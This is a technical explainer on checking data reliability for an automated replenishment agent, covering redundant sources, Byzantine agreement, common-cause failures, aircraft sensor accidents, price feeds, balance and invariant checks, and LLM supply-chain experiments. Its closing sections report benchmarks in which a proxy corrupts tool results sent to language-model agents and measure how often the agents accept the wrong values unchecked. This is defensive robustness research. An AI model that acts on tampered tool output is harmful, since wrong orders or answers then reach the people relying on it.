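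The result can also jump when one endpoint moves slightly. If the highest range starts at 1,090, it just touches the middle one and the result is 990–1,090. If it starts at 1,091, it touches nothing and the result shrinks to 990–1,010. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a theorem-proving program to confirm that Marzullo's range always contains the correct value if the number of bad sources stays within the assumed limit. He generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose output changes only a little when the readings do. For three sources and one bad one, its range runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit, which gives 990–1,090 in both cases. This method is steadier, but its range is sometimes wider than necessary.

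Ranges make it easy to account for old data. Marzullo widens a thermometer's range by the most the temperature could have changed since the reading. Similarly, if a store counted 300 units two days ago, sells at most 40 a day and has had no deliveries or returns, it has between 220 and 300 units today. The agent can then keep using a stale source, but that source has less influence on how precise the answer is.

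The agent also needs a rule for acting on a range. In Marzullo's example of a chemical reactor, a relief valve should open if any pressure in the range exceeds the safe limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A catalyst should be added only if every pressure in the range is above the required minimum. A replenishment agent could reorder baby formula if any demand figure in the range would empty the shelf, but order only enough fresh fish to meet the lowest figure.

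### When three sources are not enough

The 2f + 1 count assumes that a bad source can supply any value. If bad sources always fail detectably, for instance by returning nothing, f + 1 sources are enough, because the agent can use any source that remains.

Marzullo's method needs more sources if a bad one can give a range that is far too wide without the agent noticing. Suppose the stores' systems give 900–1,010, the bookings give 990–1,100 and a broken feed gives 0–5,000. Every point in either correct range lies in at least two ranges, so the result is 900–1,100, which contains the true value but is wider than either correct range. A fourth source giving 950–1,050 would narrow the result to that range, since three ranges would then have to overlap. Handling f bad sources this way takes 3f + 1 sources in total. An agent that knows how wide each range should be can reject 0–5,000 and needs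 only 2f + 1.

The number 3f + 1 is better known from a different problem, in which several parties must agree on a value and some of them may lie. Suppose the distributor's three warehouse agents, North, East and South, must use the same order figure to divide a shipment. North sends its figure to the other two, which then compare what they received. South received 1,000, but East claims it received 1,500.

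Either East is lying about North's figure, or North sent two different figures. South receives the same messages in both cases. If East is lying, North is honest and South should use the 1,000 it received from North. Since South can't tell which case it is in, it has to use 1,000 in both. If North did send two figures, East has to use the 1,500 it received from North for the same reason, so the two honest agents act on different figures.

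A fourth warehouse, West, solves the problem. If North sends 1,000 to South and West but 1,500 to East, the three receivers exchange their figures, and each ends up with the same list of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 and takes the median, 1,000. If North is honest and East lies, South and West still have two correct copies each. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that without signatures, no method can tolerate f liars among fewer than 3f + 1 parties.

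A single agent needs fewer sources because a bad source can give it only one value at a time, and the sources don't relay each other's values. Among several parties, a liar can give each of them a different value and misquote the others. Digital signatures prevent the misquoting, because East can't alter a message that North has signed. If North signs two different figures, the signatures prove that North is at fault. Three parties can then tolerate one liar among them as long as messages arrive on time. If messages may take arbitrarily long, tolerating f liars requires 3f + 1 parties even with signatures.

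| Situation | To survive one bad source | To survive two | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sources reveal themselves | 2 | 3 | f + 1 |
| One agent takes a median | 3 | 5 | 2f + 1 |
| One agent combines ranges that may be far too wide | 4 | 7 | 3f + 1 |
| Parties must agree without signatures | 4 | 7 | 3f + 1 |

The replenishment agent is a single program, so the second row applies to it. If the distributor ran several copies of the agent for reliability, a compromised source could send each copy a different figure. Marzullo notes that copies of a control program need an agreement protocol to share sensor values.

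### Sources that fail together

All these counts concern how many sources are bad, and say nothing about how likely that number is. Suppose each of three feeds is wrong in 1% of weeks, and the feeds fail independently. The median can be wrong only if at least two are wrong in the same week, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 64 years. Even this is slightly pessimistic, because if one wrong feed is too high and another too low, the median is still correct.

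Now suppose all three feeds copy one upstream record that is wrong in 1% of weeks. The median is then wrong as often as a single feed, about once every two years. The agent also can't detect the error by comparing the feeds, because all three contain the same wrong value, whereas independent errors usually make feeds disagree.

Real feeds tend to fall between these extremes. Suppose each feed makes its own copying errors in 1% of weeks and the shared record is wrong in only 0.1%:

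| Number of feeds | Median wrong because of copying errors | Median wrong because of the shared record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Going from one feed to three removes most of the errors. Adding two more removes very few, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the record the feeds share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also happens when several language models read the same bad document.

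An operator can check past errors for signs of a shared cause. If three feeds were independent and each was wrong in 1% of weeks, the chance of two being wrong in the same week at least once over two years would be only about 3%. A single such week is therefore a good reason to find out where the feeds get their data. Records that match to the last unit every week are also suspicious, since separate counts normally differ a little.

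To guard against attacks, the operator has to count the separate places where someone could alter the data. If the carrier's booking system imports its quantities from the ordering system, the clerk controls two of the agent's three sources, and the median will be the clerk's figure of 1,500.

### Frozen sensors on flight 888T

In November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, as XL Airways flight 888T, for a check of its systems before it went back to its owner. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet, and the aircraft later crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

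Albright (2016) reproduces findings from the final report on the flight. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. The rinse put water into two sensors from separate systems, one for the captain's instruments and one for the copilot's. The water froze at altitude, and both sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning of these nearly simultaneous blockages at nearly the same angle.

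Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft to test the protections that should have prevented a stall. The frozen sensors still showed a normal cruising angle, so the protections never activated. At 99 knots the third sensor triggered a stall warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report. The captain lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds later. The investigators also criticised the crew for improvising the test at about 4,000 feet, when the Airbus manual set a minimum of about 10,000 feet.

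The stall warning shows that the third sensor was working and that the aircraft still used it to warn of stalls. According to the findings in Albright, the two frozen sensors disabled the protections, but there is no finding that the computers had rejected the third sensor.

Computers clearly did reject a working sensor on another Airbus six years later. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a flight computer that pushed the nose down because two sensors had frozen. About a minute into the descent, it rejected the data from the third unit because that unit's working sensor disagreed with the frozen ones. Technicians on the ground made a similar mistake when they first suggested switching off the third unit if necessary, which the crew did without effect. The technicians suspected the other two units only after looking at the sensor values. The crew regained control and landed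 safely. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator on replacing such sensors, also describes two blocked sensors causing an A321 to pitch down.

Flight 888T also shows how a comparison can raise a false alarm. As the aircraft rolled and pitched violently, air flowed differently around different parts of it, so its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and dropped to a simpler mode, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This switched off the automatic trim and left the stabiliser in its full nose-up position. Records from a store's till and its warehouse can likewise differ for an hour during a delivery without either being wrong.

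One check did find a problem before the crash. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

### Price feeds for lending contracts

Automated lending contracts are programs on a blockchain that lend money against collateral, usually other digital assets. If the collateral loses too much value, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral in return at a small discount. This protects lenders only if the contract has an accurate price for the collateral. The contract can't look up prices on the internet, so it uses a price feed that outside reporters supply.

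A typical feed takes medians at two levels. Each reporter collects the price from several data providers and takes the median, so one bad provider has little effect. The feed then takes the median of the reporters' answers. If five reporters give $2,198, $2,200, $2,201, $2,203 and $22, the result is $2,200. Some networks have the reporters agree on a single signed report. Because internet messages can arrive late, these networks often use 3f + 1 reporters to tolerate f bad ones, so a group of 31 can tolerate ten.

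Other feeds average the price over time, usually on an exchange that itself runs on a blockchain. Each price counts in proportion to how long it lasted:

average = Σ(price × duration) / Σ(duration).

If an asset trades at $100 for 29 minutes and an error puts it at $1,000 for one minute, the 30-minute average is $130. A shorter error would move the average less. The average also reacts slowly to real changes. If the price falls from $100 to $60 and stays there, the average is still about $87 ten minutes later, and a borrower can get a loan based on that outdated value. Neither method helps if someone manipulates the traded price itself, because then every reporter correctly reports a distorted price.

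Feeds can also fail after the reporters have submitted their prices. In February 2026, the lending protocol Moonwell changed its feed for cbETH, a token that represents ether held by the exchange Coinbase. The new feed used the price of cbETH in ether, about 1.12, but did not multiply it by the dollar price of ether. The contract therefore valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Traders repaid small amounts of debt and took the collateral almost for free, leaving the protocol with about $1.8 million in bad debt.

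More reporters would not have prevented this, since the figure of 1.12 was correct for the quantity it described. The faulty step came after the median, so every reporter's answer went through it. A history check would have caught the error, because the price appeared to fall by more than 99.9% in a single update.

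## Checking different quantities against one another

Comparing sources requires at least two records of the same quantity, and many quantities have only one. Even if the replenishment agent has no access to the stores' own systems or the carrier's bookings, it can compare the order feed with till sales and stock. Orders, sales and stock are different quantities, but they must be consistent with one another, because stores order goods either to replace what they have sold or to change how much they hold.

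### The balance check

In an ordinary week, then,

orders = till sales + planned change in stock.

The agent subtracts the right side from the left to get a residual:

r = orders − till sales − planned change in stock.

Suppose r had a standard deviation of 60 units in past weeks. The standard deviation isn't zero because stores order in full cases and some order a day late. It is smaller than the forecast error of 100 units because an ordinary rise in demand raises sales and orders together and cancels out of r. A threshold of three standard deviations would be 180 units.

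The table shows three weeks in which the stores planned no change in stock:

| Orders in feed | Till sales | Residual r | 40% rule | Balance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,010 | 490 | alarm | alarm |
| 1,390 | 1,010 | 380 | no alarm | alarm |
| 1,500 | 1,450 | 50 | alarm | no alarm |

In the first week, the clerk added about 500 units, and both checks catch it. In the second week, the clerk knows the 40% rule and stays at 39%, entering 1,390. The history check, set at three standard deviations, would still catch this because its limit is 1,300. If the clerk entered 1,250 instead, the order would pass the history check at 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, but the residual of 240 units would be four standard deviations and raise an alarm.

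The order in the third week is for a real promotion, but a history check can't distinguish it from the false order in the first week. Till sales of 1,450 show that customers are buying the goods, so a reviewer can approve the order quickly. To get a false order of 1,500 through the balance check in a normal week, the clerk would also have to change the till data or the stock plan.

The balance check also finds small, lasting changes sooner. An extra 100 units a week shifts r by 1.7 standard deviations, compared with one standard deviation in the history check. CUSUM with the same settings as before (k = 0.5, h = 5) would then raise an alarm after about five weeks instead of ten.

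An alarm doesn't show which number is wrong. A residual of 490 could also mean that the till feed lost a third of its sales in a week when the stores really sold 1,500 units. A second balance can help. Goods delivered to the stores, minus goods sold, should equal the change in counted stock. If this balance holds, the till data is probably complete and the order feed is more likely to be wrong.

### Correct data that fail the check

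Stores often stock up before a promotion. If the plan includes 480 extra units, an order of 1,500 with sales of 1,010 leaves a residual of only 10. If a buyer forgets to add those units to the plan, the residual is 490 and the agent raises a false alarm. The check depends on an accurate plan, and anyone who can edit the plan can use it to hide a false order.

Late deliveries also upset the balance. Suppose a truck with 400 units is several days late. The stores run low and order another 400 as a precaution, so orders reach 1,400 while sales stay near 1,000. When the truck arrives, the stores have too much stock and cut their next order. The residual is about +400 in one week and −400 in a later one. An agent can distinguish this from a clerk inflating orders by adding up the residuals over a month, because those from the delay roughly cancel while those from the inflated orders keep accumulating.

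Wrong stock records cause a different problem. A store's system may list 300 units that thieves took months ago. When staff count the shelves and find the gap, the store orders 300 units more than it sold. The order and the sales are both correct, but r is five standard deviations from zero. The corrupted input was the stock record, which had earlier caused the system to order too little because it counted the stolen units as stock.

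In a shortage, stores that expect to receive half of what they order may order twice as much as they need. The feed then shows orders for 2,000 units a week against sales of 1,000. The stores did order 2,000, so the input is correct and the alarm is false. The alarm is still useful, because the stores will cancel or cut their orders once supply recovers, and an agent that bought 2,000 units a week would be left with the surplus.

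### Why orders vary more than sales

Inflated orders during a shortage are one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows with each step from shop to factory. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described the effect in 1997. According to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, they attributed it to rationing, order batching, price changes and the way firms process demand signals.

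A store that sells 1,000 units a week but batches its orders fortnightly places weekly orders of 2,000, 0, 2,000 and 0. The balance check would raise an alarm every week unless it covered a full ordering cycle. A temporary discount has a similar effect, because buyers order several weeks' supply while the price is low and little afterwards.

The way firms respond to demand can amplify a change in sales, even when each firm follows a sensible rule. Suppose stores keep three weeks of expected sales in stock or on order, and expect each week's sales to match the last week's. When sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100 units, the stores order 1,100 to replace what they sold and 3 × 100 = 300 more to raise their stock, for a total of 1,400. If the distributor follows the same rule, it sees orders rise by 400 and buys 1,400 + 3 × 400 = 2,600 units from the manufacturer, so a 10% rise in sales has led to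 a 160% rise in the distributor's orders. The next week, sales stay at 1,100 and the stores order 1,100. The distributor sees orders fall by 300, so it orders only 1,100 − 3 × 300 = 200.

Forecasting from an average of several weeks reduces the swings. If the stores average the last p weeks of sales and keep L weeks of that average in stock or on order, their order in week t is

q(t) = s(t) + (L / p) × (s(t) − s(t−p)),

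where s(t) is sales in week t. The last term is the planned change in stock. It has this form because the average changes only by the newest week's sales minus the oldest week's, divided by p. If weekly sales vary independently around a constant mean, then

variance of orders / variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)².

For L = 3 and p = 4, the variance ratio is 1.75² + 0.75² ≈ 3.6, so the standard deviation of orders is 1.9 times that of sales. With a 12-week average, the ratio falls to about 1.6, but the stores respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

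The agent can use the same formula to improve its check. In the example with sales of 1,100 and orders of 1,400, it would find a residual of 300 and raise an alarm if it assumed no planned change in stock. If it knew the stores' ordering rule, it would calculate the planned increase of 300 from the till data and find a residual of zero.

### Supply chains run by language models

The distributor's customers and suppliers may also use language-model agents to place orders. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek and GPT models played the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer in the Beer Game. Customers bought between 0 and 8 units each period, with every number equally likely throughout the game, so the agents had no trend to respond to. Order variance still rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the model. The agents gave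 too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received, a mistake human players also make.

Jiang and colleagues then let the agents see stock and backlogs at the other stages. Average order variance fell by 31% to 56%, and median variance by 10% to 41%. The larger drop in the average suggests much of the benefit came from preventing a few extreme runs. Replacing a single agent with a stronger reasoning model was less reliable. Without shared information, a stronger model anywhere above the retailer made orders vary more, because it reacted more strongly to distorted orders from below.

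*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* tested shared sales data more directly. When every agent received the current week's customer demand, total costs fell by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Stock data helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which conflicts with what Jiang and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models, and one measured cost while the other measured order variance, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a real supply chain.

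These results show that agents can order better when they know what customers buy. Nobody corrupted the data in either experiment, so neither tested whether an agent would recognise a false order by comparing it with sales.

Language models also add their own variation. In the same study, across 30 runs of the game with Qwen-3 4B and identical customer demand, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed widely. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not solve the problem. A supplier to such agents can therefore see orders jump even though sales haven't changed and nobody has altered the data.

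The agents' instructions also affect how much they amplify orders. In the Beer Game experiments in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), agents that put avoiding stockouts first amplified orders most when they had no shared information, and agents that balanced stock costs against stockouts amplified them least. If a large customer changed its agent's prompt, the usual error of 60 units could suddenly be out of date. Until the distributor estimated that error again, it would get many false alarms or miss corruptions.

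### Testing many readings together

A power grid has far more relations between readings than the order data, and grid operators test them all at once. In a simplified model of the grid, the readings satisfy

z = Hx + e.

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the list of m meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line.
- x is the state, a list of n unknown values from which all the true flows follow. Here these are voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each substation lags behind that at a reference substation.
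- H is a table of m rows and n columns, calculated from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Each row shows how one reading depends on the state.
- e is the list of m measurement errors.

The operator doesn't know x, so a program finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. The least-squares estimate minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values that the state predicts. If all meters are equally precise, it is

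x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. The program then calculates the residuals z − Hx̂ and raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares and τ is the threshold.

Take three substations, A, B and C, with a line between each pair. Let A be the reference, and scale the two unknown angles, x_B and x_C, so that the difference between two angles equals the flow in megawatts. The flow from A to B is then x_B, the flow from A to C is x_C, and the flow from B to C is x_C − x_B. If the true flows are 50, 80 and 30, they fit together exactly. Now suppose the meter between B and C wrongly shows 60:

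| Line | Reading z | Best fit Hx̂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A to C | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| B to C | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The best estimate is x_B = 40 and x_C = 90, and the size of the residual is √300 ≈ 17.3. If each meter normally has an error of 2 megawatts, a threshold of 6 gives false alarms in about 0.27% of tests. The residual is well above this threshold, so it raises an alarm.

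The test works only because there are three readings for two unknowns. With only the meters from A to B and from B to C, the readings 50 and 60 would give x_B = 50 and x_C = 110. This state fits both readings exactly, so the residual would be zero and the operator would believe that 110 megawatts flow from A to C. Whenever there are as many unknowns as independent readings, every set of readings, true or false, has a state that fits it exactly.

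The location of the extra readings also matters. If a line in the south of a grid has only one meter and no other reading depends on the flow there, a thousand spare meters in the north can't be used to check it.

In the triangle, all three residuals have the same size, so the operator knows that some meter is wrong but not which. Suppose a fourth meter measures the total power leaving A on these two lines. If it shows the expected 50 + 80 = 130, and only one meter is faulty, the fault must be in the meter between B and C.

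In a large grid, normal variation in the sum of squared residuals can hide a single bad reading. If meter errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sum averages m − n, the number of spare readings. With 1,000 spare readings, it averages 1,000 and normally varies by about 45. A reading that is wrong by five standard deviations adds at most about 25, so the operator has to check individual residuals as well as the sum.

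The balance check on orders is a small version of this test. It has three readings (orders, sales and change in stock) but only two unknowns, because any two of these quantities determine the third. In both cases, an attacker who changes several readings together can leave the residual unchanged.

### Relations from engineers and relations from data

An operator can use physics or accounting to write down how readings should relate, or let a program look for these relations in past data. Researchers have tested both approaches on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Its published recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks.

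The tanks at SWaT obey the same kind of balance as a shop's stock. Over a short interval Δt, the change in water level is

ΔL = (Δt / A) × (inflow − outflow),

where A is the area of the tank's base. Inflow corresponds to deliveries, outflow to sales and the water level to stock. In one attack, the attackers lowered a tank's reported level by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed that the tank was filling. A second kind of relation links pumps to flows: a running pump should produce its usual flow, and a stopped one none.

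Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, took these two forms from physics but had a program fit the numbers to normal data. They set the tolerance for each relation at 1.5 times the residual that normal data exceeds only once in 1,000 readings. To test the relations, they multiplied the flow readings by 1.3 and left the water levels unchanged. Every reading stayed within its normal range, but across three water-system datasets, 27% to 99% of the altered rows broke at least one relation.

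Recorded attacks were harder to catch. The program first found five relations at SWaT. With less strict criteria it found nine, including balances that link several stages of the plant. Only the larger set caught a ten-hour attack that drained water between stages. Nijsse and colleagues relaxed the criteria after the smaller set had missed this attack, so the result for the larger set is probably somewhat optimistic. The larger set also raised more false alarms. The share of normal rows that broke a relation rose from 0.21% to 0.36%, which at one row every five seconds is an increase from about 36 rows a day to 62. That number is harmless for rejecting whole batches of bad training data, which is their purpose, but too high for an operator who has to investigate each alarm.

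In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave five language models descriptions, tables and diagrams from the plant's documents and asked which readings should depend on one another. The models produced 80 different relations for SWaT. A statistical test on recorded data kept 38 and rejected the rest as weak or unsupported. For WADI, a related test plant that distributes water to simulated consumers, 12 of 74 passed. The detector fits each relation to a moving window of data and raises an alarm when the fit becomes unusually poor.

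Three earlier studies tested relations in other ways. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) derived two relations from SWaT's design. In a preliminary trial, detectors based on them caught both of the test attacks the paper describes and raised no false alarms on the normal data. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) tested relations built into a water plant's own controllers while invited teams attacked the plant. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) learned a relation from data and tested it on a simulator of SWaT.

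| Study | Relations | Tested on | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijsse and colleagues | 5, fitted to data | SWaT | 12 of 35 |
| Nijsse and colleagues | 9, fitted to data | SWaT | 20 of 35 |
| Nijsse and colleagues | 7, fitted to data | WADI | 3 of 14 |
| Abshari and colleagues | 38, from documents, screened on data | SWaT | 29 of 36 |
| Abshari and colleagues | 12, from documents, screened on data | WADI | 13 of 15 |
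| *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* | coded into controllers | water plant | 10 of 18 |
| *Learning from Mutants* | learned from data | simulator | 15 of 15 |

These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because each study defined a caught attack differently. Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as caught if more than 1% of its rows broke a relation, while Abshari and colleagues required only that an alarm overlap it. The Abshari detector raised 22 alarms on the SWaT data, lasting 21 minutes on average, and these overlapped 29 attacks. If each alarm could count for only one attack, as in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, the figure would be at most 22 of 36.

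Abshari and colleagues also report 100% precision, because every period of alarm overlapped an attack. Measured by individual readings, precision was only 43% and recall 22%. Most of the false alarms came just after an attack, while the moving window still contained altered data, so an operator would probably treat them as part of the same incident. The cause of the low recall is more worrying. During the ten-hour attack, the detector raised alarms at the beginning and end but not in between, because it had refitted its relations to the altered data, a weakness it shares with learning baselines.

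The paper compares its method with an older one that learned rules from data alone and caught 71% to 79% of attacks on SWaT and 41% to 47% on WADI. The comparison would suggest that documents are a better source of rules than data, especially on WADI, but it is unclear whether both methods were scored in the same way.

Which quantities a plant measures seems to matter at least as much as where the relations between them come from. Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable tank balances at WADI because nobody meters consumers' water use. In the hackfest, the controllers missed eight attacks. Six had not disturbed the process while the researchers were watching, so checking physical relations could not have revealed them. Others involved water chemistry or a cleaning stage for which no one had written a relation. A distributor would have a similar gap if its stores recorded sales but not spoiled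 or stolen goods.

Relations learned from data may also hold only under the conditions in which the data were recorded. One tank at SWaT has a nearly constant outflow, so Nijsse and colleagues could predict its level from the inflow alone. If the operators changed the outflow, that relation would raise false alarms, while the full balance, which includes the outflow, would still hold. Screening relations on normal data can also remove true ones. Abshari and colleagues found no link between a tank's level and a standby pump, probably because the pump hardly ran, but that relation would be most useful when the pump was switched on.

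An accounting relation such as goods received = goods sold + change in stock + losses doesn't depend on past conditions. It makes sense for a distributor to write down the few relations that must hold, estimate their usual error from past data, and treat any other patterns a program finds as weaker evidence.

### Metrics, traces and logs

An agent that repairs servers can compare three kinds of data about the same system. Metrics are regular measurements, such as the percentage of requests that fail. Traces record the path of each request from one program to the next. Logs are the messages that programs write when something happens. If metrics show that 20% of payments are failing, traces should contain failed payments and logs should contain error messages.

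Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, propose a simple test of this agreement. The agent summarises each kind of data as a set of comparable features, φ_m for metrics, φ_t for traces and φ_ℓ for logs. The data pass if

d(φ_m, φ_t, φ_ℓ) ≤ δ.

Here d measures the disagreement, for example as the largest difference between any two summaries after scaling, and δ is the threshold. The operator sets δ on clean data before testing it against attacks. If the data fail this check, the agent should seek further confirmation or lose some of its authority to act. Bilal and colleagues present this as a proposal and give no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

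Choosing δ may be difficult because correct data can disagree. For example, many systems save storage by keeping traces for only a small share of requests. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a minute, 2% of them fail, and the system keeps one trace in 100. The metrics will show about 200 failures a minute. The 100 traces will include two failures on average, but in about 13% of minutes they will include none. An agent that compared the metrics with the traces every minute would therefore find a disagreement about eight times an hour, even when all the data were correct. Comparing them over ten minutes would make it very unlikely that the traces include no failures, but it would delay the alarm.

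Bilal and colleagues also warn that correlated sensors may give matching readings that are wrong. On many servers, one program collects the metrics, traces and logs and sends them on. If that program keeps resending data from before a failure, all three will show a healthy server.

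## Language-model agents that check their own data

People have to write balance checks in advance, and they can't write one for every possible error. A language model can sometimes find a wrong value without a prewritten rule. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave an agent the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and a solver that returned only the root 8. The agent remarked that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the expression itself and correctly answered 3 and 8.

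A language model may check one value and accept the next without checking it, whereas a written check runs on every input. One model with no checking step answered only 21 of 29 problems correctly after a tool returned a wrong result. With clean data, it got all 28 problems right for which it submitted an answer.

The model's own knowledge also helps it check some values more than others. It can solve a quadratic equation unaided, but to check how many units the stores ordered this week, it has to fetch other data and compare it with the order feed.

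### Wrong results over intact tables

Tao and Yin's benchmark, ToxicBench, tests whether language-model agents check their own data. An agent gets a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue, and tools for reading the table and calculating with it. A proxy program between the tools and the agent lets a tool run normally, then changes its result. The table stays intact, so the agent can still find the right answer by reading the rows. Most tables have no more than a dozen rows. The agent does each task once with the proxy on and once with it off.

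The main test used 118 tasks and a GPT model in three frameworks, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools:

| Framework | Correct, clean data | Correct, proxy on | Fall in points | Wrong result reached the agent | Accepted it without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 86% | 27% |

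In some runs, the agent never called the affected tool, so it never received the wrong result. The last column counts only the runs in which the agent did receive it. The fall for smolagents was 39 points across all runs, but about 53 points in the affected runs if the unaffected ones went as well as runs with clean data.

On a smaller set of tasks, Tao and Yin compared three models. The table averages results across the three frameworks and separates tasks about numbers from tasks about meaning, such as what a column contains or which group a result belongs to.

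| Model | Numbers, clean | Numbers, proxy on | Meaning, clean | Meaning, proxy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

The framework mattered about as much as the model. With the proxy on, GPT-5.4-mini got 32% of the number tasks right in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents, but on the tasks about meaning it got 79% in LangGraph and 46% in smolagents. An operator who changes the framework should test the agent again, even if the model stays the same.

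### Which errors agents check

Agents checked some kinds of result far more often than others. These figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and framework:

| What the proxy changed | Correct answers | Runs with a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied a total, average or rate by a factor | 50% | 21% |
| Put the wrong entry at the top of a ranking | 58% | 17% |
| Attached a correct amount to the wrong name | 59% | 21% |
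| Swapped the treatment and control groups | 59% | 18% |
| Supplied an outdated description of the data | 65% | 67% |
| Returned search results that favoured a wrong answer | 69% | 44% |
| Swapped the meanings of two columns | 96% | 46% |

A fresh check means that the agent went back to the data after receiving the wrong result. Agents did this in only about one in five runs when the proxy had changed a calculated result or the name attached to it, but in two thirds of the runs with an outdated description. They seem to assume that a calculated result needs no further checking. This is a problem for the replenishment agent, because an order of 1,500 instead of 1,000 is a calculated total multiplied by 1.5.

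The proxy delivered some kinds of error more reliably than others, so the table gives only a rough ranking of them. Scaled totals reached the agent in only 68% of runs but still produced more wrong answers than any other kind of error.

### Trying again and asking for verification

An operator might try to fix this by telling the agent to verify its answer. Tao and Yin compared such an instruction with a plain second attempt, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. In the plain version, the model starts the task again without seeing its first answer, and the program keeps the second answer. In the verification version, the model receives its first answer as an unproven claim and must check it against the data. A third version adds a checklist of things to look for, such as units, filters and column meanings.

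| Method | Correct, proxy on | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification prompt | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification prompt with checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain second attempt did best because the proxy changed only the first suitable tool result in each run. A model that started again could repeat the query, receive the true result and answer correctly without suspecting an error.

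Retrying therefore works well for temporary faults. If a file transfer garbles the order feed once, fetching the file again will probably give the right number. But if the clerk has changed the order in the ordering system, the agent will get 1,500 however often it retries.

The verification prompt probably did better than its 90% score. It scored only about 92% on clean data, so most of its shortfall had nothing to do with corruption. Some of the shortfall came from the automatic scoring. Two people marked the answers to 20 tasks of these kinds by hand and accepted four verification answers from corrupted runs that the automatic scorer had marked wrong. By their count, the plain second attempt and the verification prompt both scored 100%, compared with 80% for a single attempt. The benefit of going back to the data therefore looks well supported, but a retry may be no better than verification.

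### When the check returns the same error

Tao and Yin then controlled what the agent received when it looked at the data a second time. They wrote 24 questions about three public data sets on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Each tool result contained the answer in three formats, and the agents had a general warning that tool results might be inaccurate.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 24 questions correctly with unaltered tool results, 20 when the proxy changed one of the three copies of the number, and none when the proxy changed all three. A test that leaves a correct copy in the tool's output can therefore make an agent look much more resistant to corrupted data than it is.

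Each question then went to a second stage, either as a retry from the beginning or as a review of the earlier work, and each version ran twice. The agent received a new result for the same query, which was either clean or corrupted:

| Second stage | Clean result | Corrupted result |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The only review that failed on clean data ran out of permitted steps while paging through the raw values. With corrupted data, 94 of the 96 answers repeated the wrong number, and the other two also scaled it incorrectly.

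The agents could have avoided the corruption, because the proxy changed only one query. For example, an agent with a false average could have run a simple balance check by asking for the sum and the count and dividing the sum by the count. None of the agents with corrupted results tried this. Agents reviewing earlier work had received a second result that matched the first, which may have seemed enough. The earlier result was not visible to agents starting again, so they had nothing to compare the new one with.

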